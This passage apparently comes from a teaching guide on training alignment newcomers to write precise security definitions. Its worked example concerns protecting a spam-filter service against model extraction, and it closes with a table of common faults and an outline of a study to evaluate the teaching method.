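For correctness, the learner requires that *S*, during a customer's first 10,000 messages, block at least 98% of the messages that *f* blocks and approve at least 99.9% of those that *f* approves. The second figure has to be stricter. If *f* blocks 1,000 of every 100,000 messages, a service that wrongly blocked 2% of the other 99,000 would stop 1,980 genuine messages, almost twice the number of spam messages.

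The defence is secure for *q* queries if, for every permitted adversary *A*, there is a program *B* that makes no queries, takes about as long as *A*, and has a probability of winning at most ε below *A*'s. Suppose *A* wins 70% of the time and the best *B* wins 60% of the time, because anyone can train a similar filter on public spam. *A*'s advantage is then 0.1, measured from *B*'s 60% because neither 0 nor 1/2 would be a sensible baseline.

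The learner then explains the rule that *h* cannot call *S*. Without it, *A* could output a program that forwards every message to the company's own service. That program would score very well, but *A* would have stolen nothing. The learner also tests the definition against two useless defences. A service that answers at random fails the correctness condition. A service that shuts down after ten messages would pass a condition about a single message, so the condition covers 10,000.

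This answer scores 11. It loses a point on the adversary's powers because the learner hasn't specified whether *q* counts queries from one account or from all accounts. If Protect allows 10,000 messages per account, an adversary with 20 accounts can make 200,000 queries.

A teacher can then ask what happens when the adversary behaves exactly like a customer. The adversary gets mostly correct answers and can train a copy on them. Suppose the filter gives each message a public spam rating and blocks those above a secret threshold, one of 1,024 equally likely values. Without a defence, ten well-chosen messages reveal the threshold, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A defence may blur the exact value, but it can't hide the rough position from someone who sends ordinary messages, since customers need that information too. For many kinds of model, then, no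 defence meets the definition once *q* is large. A learner who concludes from this that the company can promise security only up to some number of queries understands the definition better than the score alone shows.

### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows in a draft | Question for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the secret, not its use | "Cannot find the weights" | What if the weights stay hidden but a rival has an equally good filter? |
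| A motive in place of access | "A malicious user tries to…" | Which subroutines can this user call, and how often? |
| Excluding one attack | "Cannot copy the filter by sending random messages" | What if the messages aren't random? |
| Leaving the verdict to a person | "A useful copy", "meaningful information" | Can you write the function that returns true or false? |
| Borrowed baseline | Subtracting 1/2 when there is no hidden bit | How often would someone win without attacking? |
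| Reversed order | "For every adversary there is a defence" | Must the company choose its defence before it knows the adversary? |

The reversed order is the easiest to miss, because the sentence sounds like a strong promise. It lets the company use a different defence for each adversary. If an adversary always starts with the same message, the defence against it can be to recognise that message and refuse to answer anything else. In the correct order, the company must first fix one defence, which must work against every adversary.

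Two of these faults are easier to miss in speech than in writing, because a learner who explains a draft aloud tends to add the missing limits on access or use their own judgement about what counts as a useful copy. The marker should therefore score the written draft before discussing it with the learner.

### What a study would need

Nobody seems to have published a study that followed alignment newcomers who learned to write definitions this way. The closest evidence is researchers' own accounts of what helped them and the results of the Alignment Research Center's contest, which didn't measure what entrants could do beforehand.

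A useful study would need more learners than most courses have. Suppose 30% of untrained learners can write a passing definition for an unseen problem, and training raises this to 60%. Researchers would need about 42 learners in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Iliad's April course had 16 students, so the study would take more than five classes of that size. Given what Sala and Gobet found, the comparison group should spend the same hours on a plausible alternative, such as reading finished definitions, and the markers shouldn't know which group wrote which answer. A second test a few months later would show whether the skill lasts.
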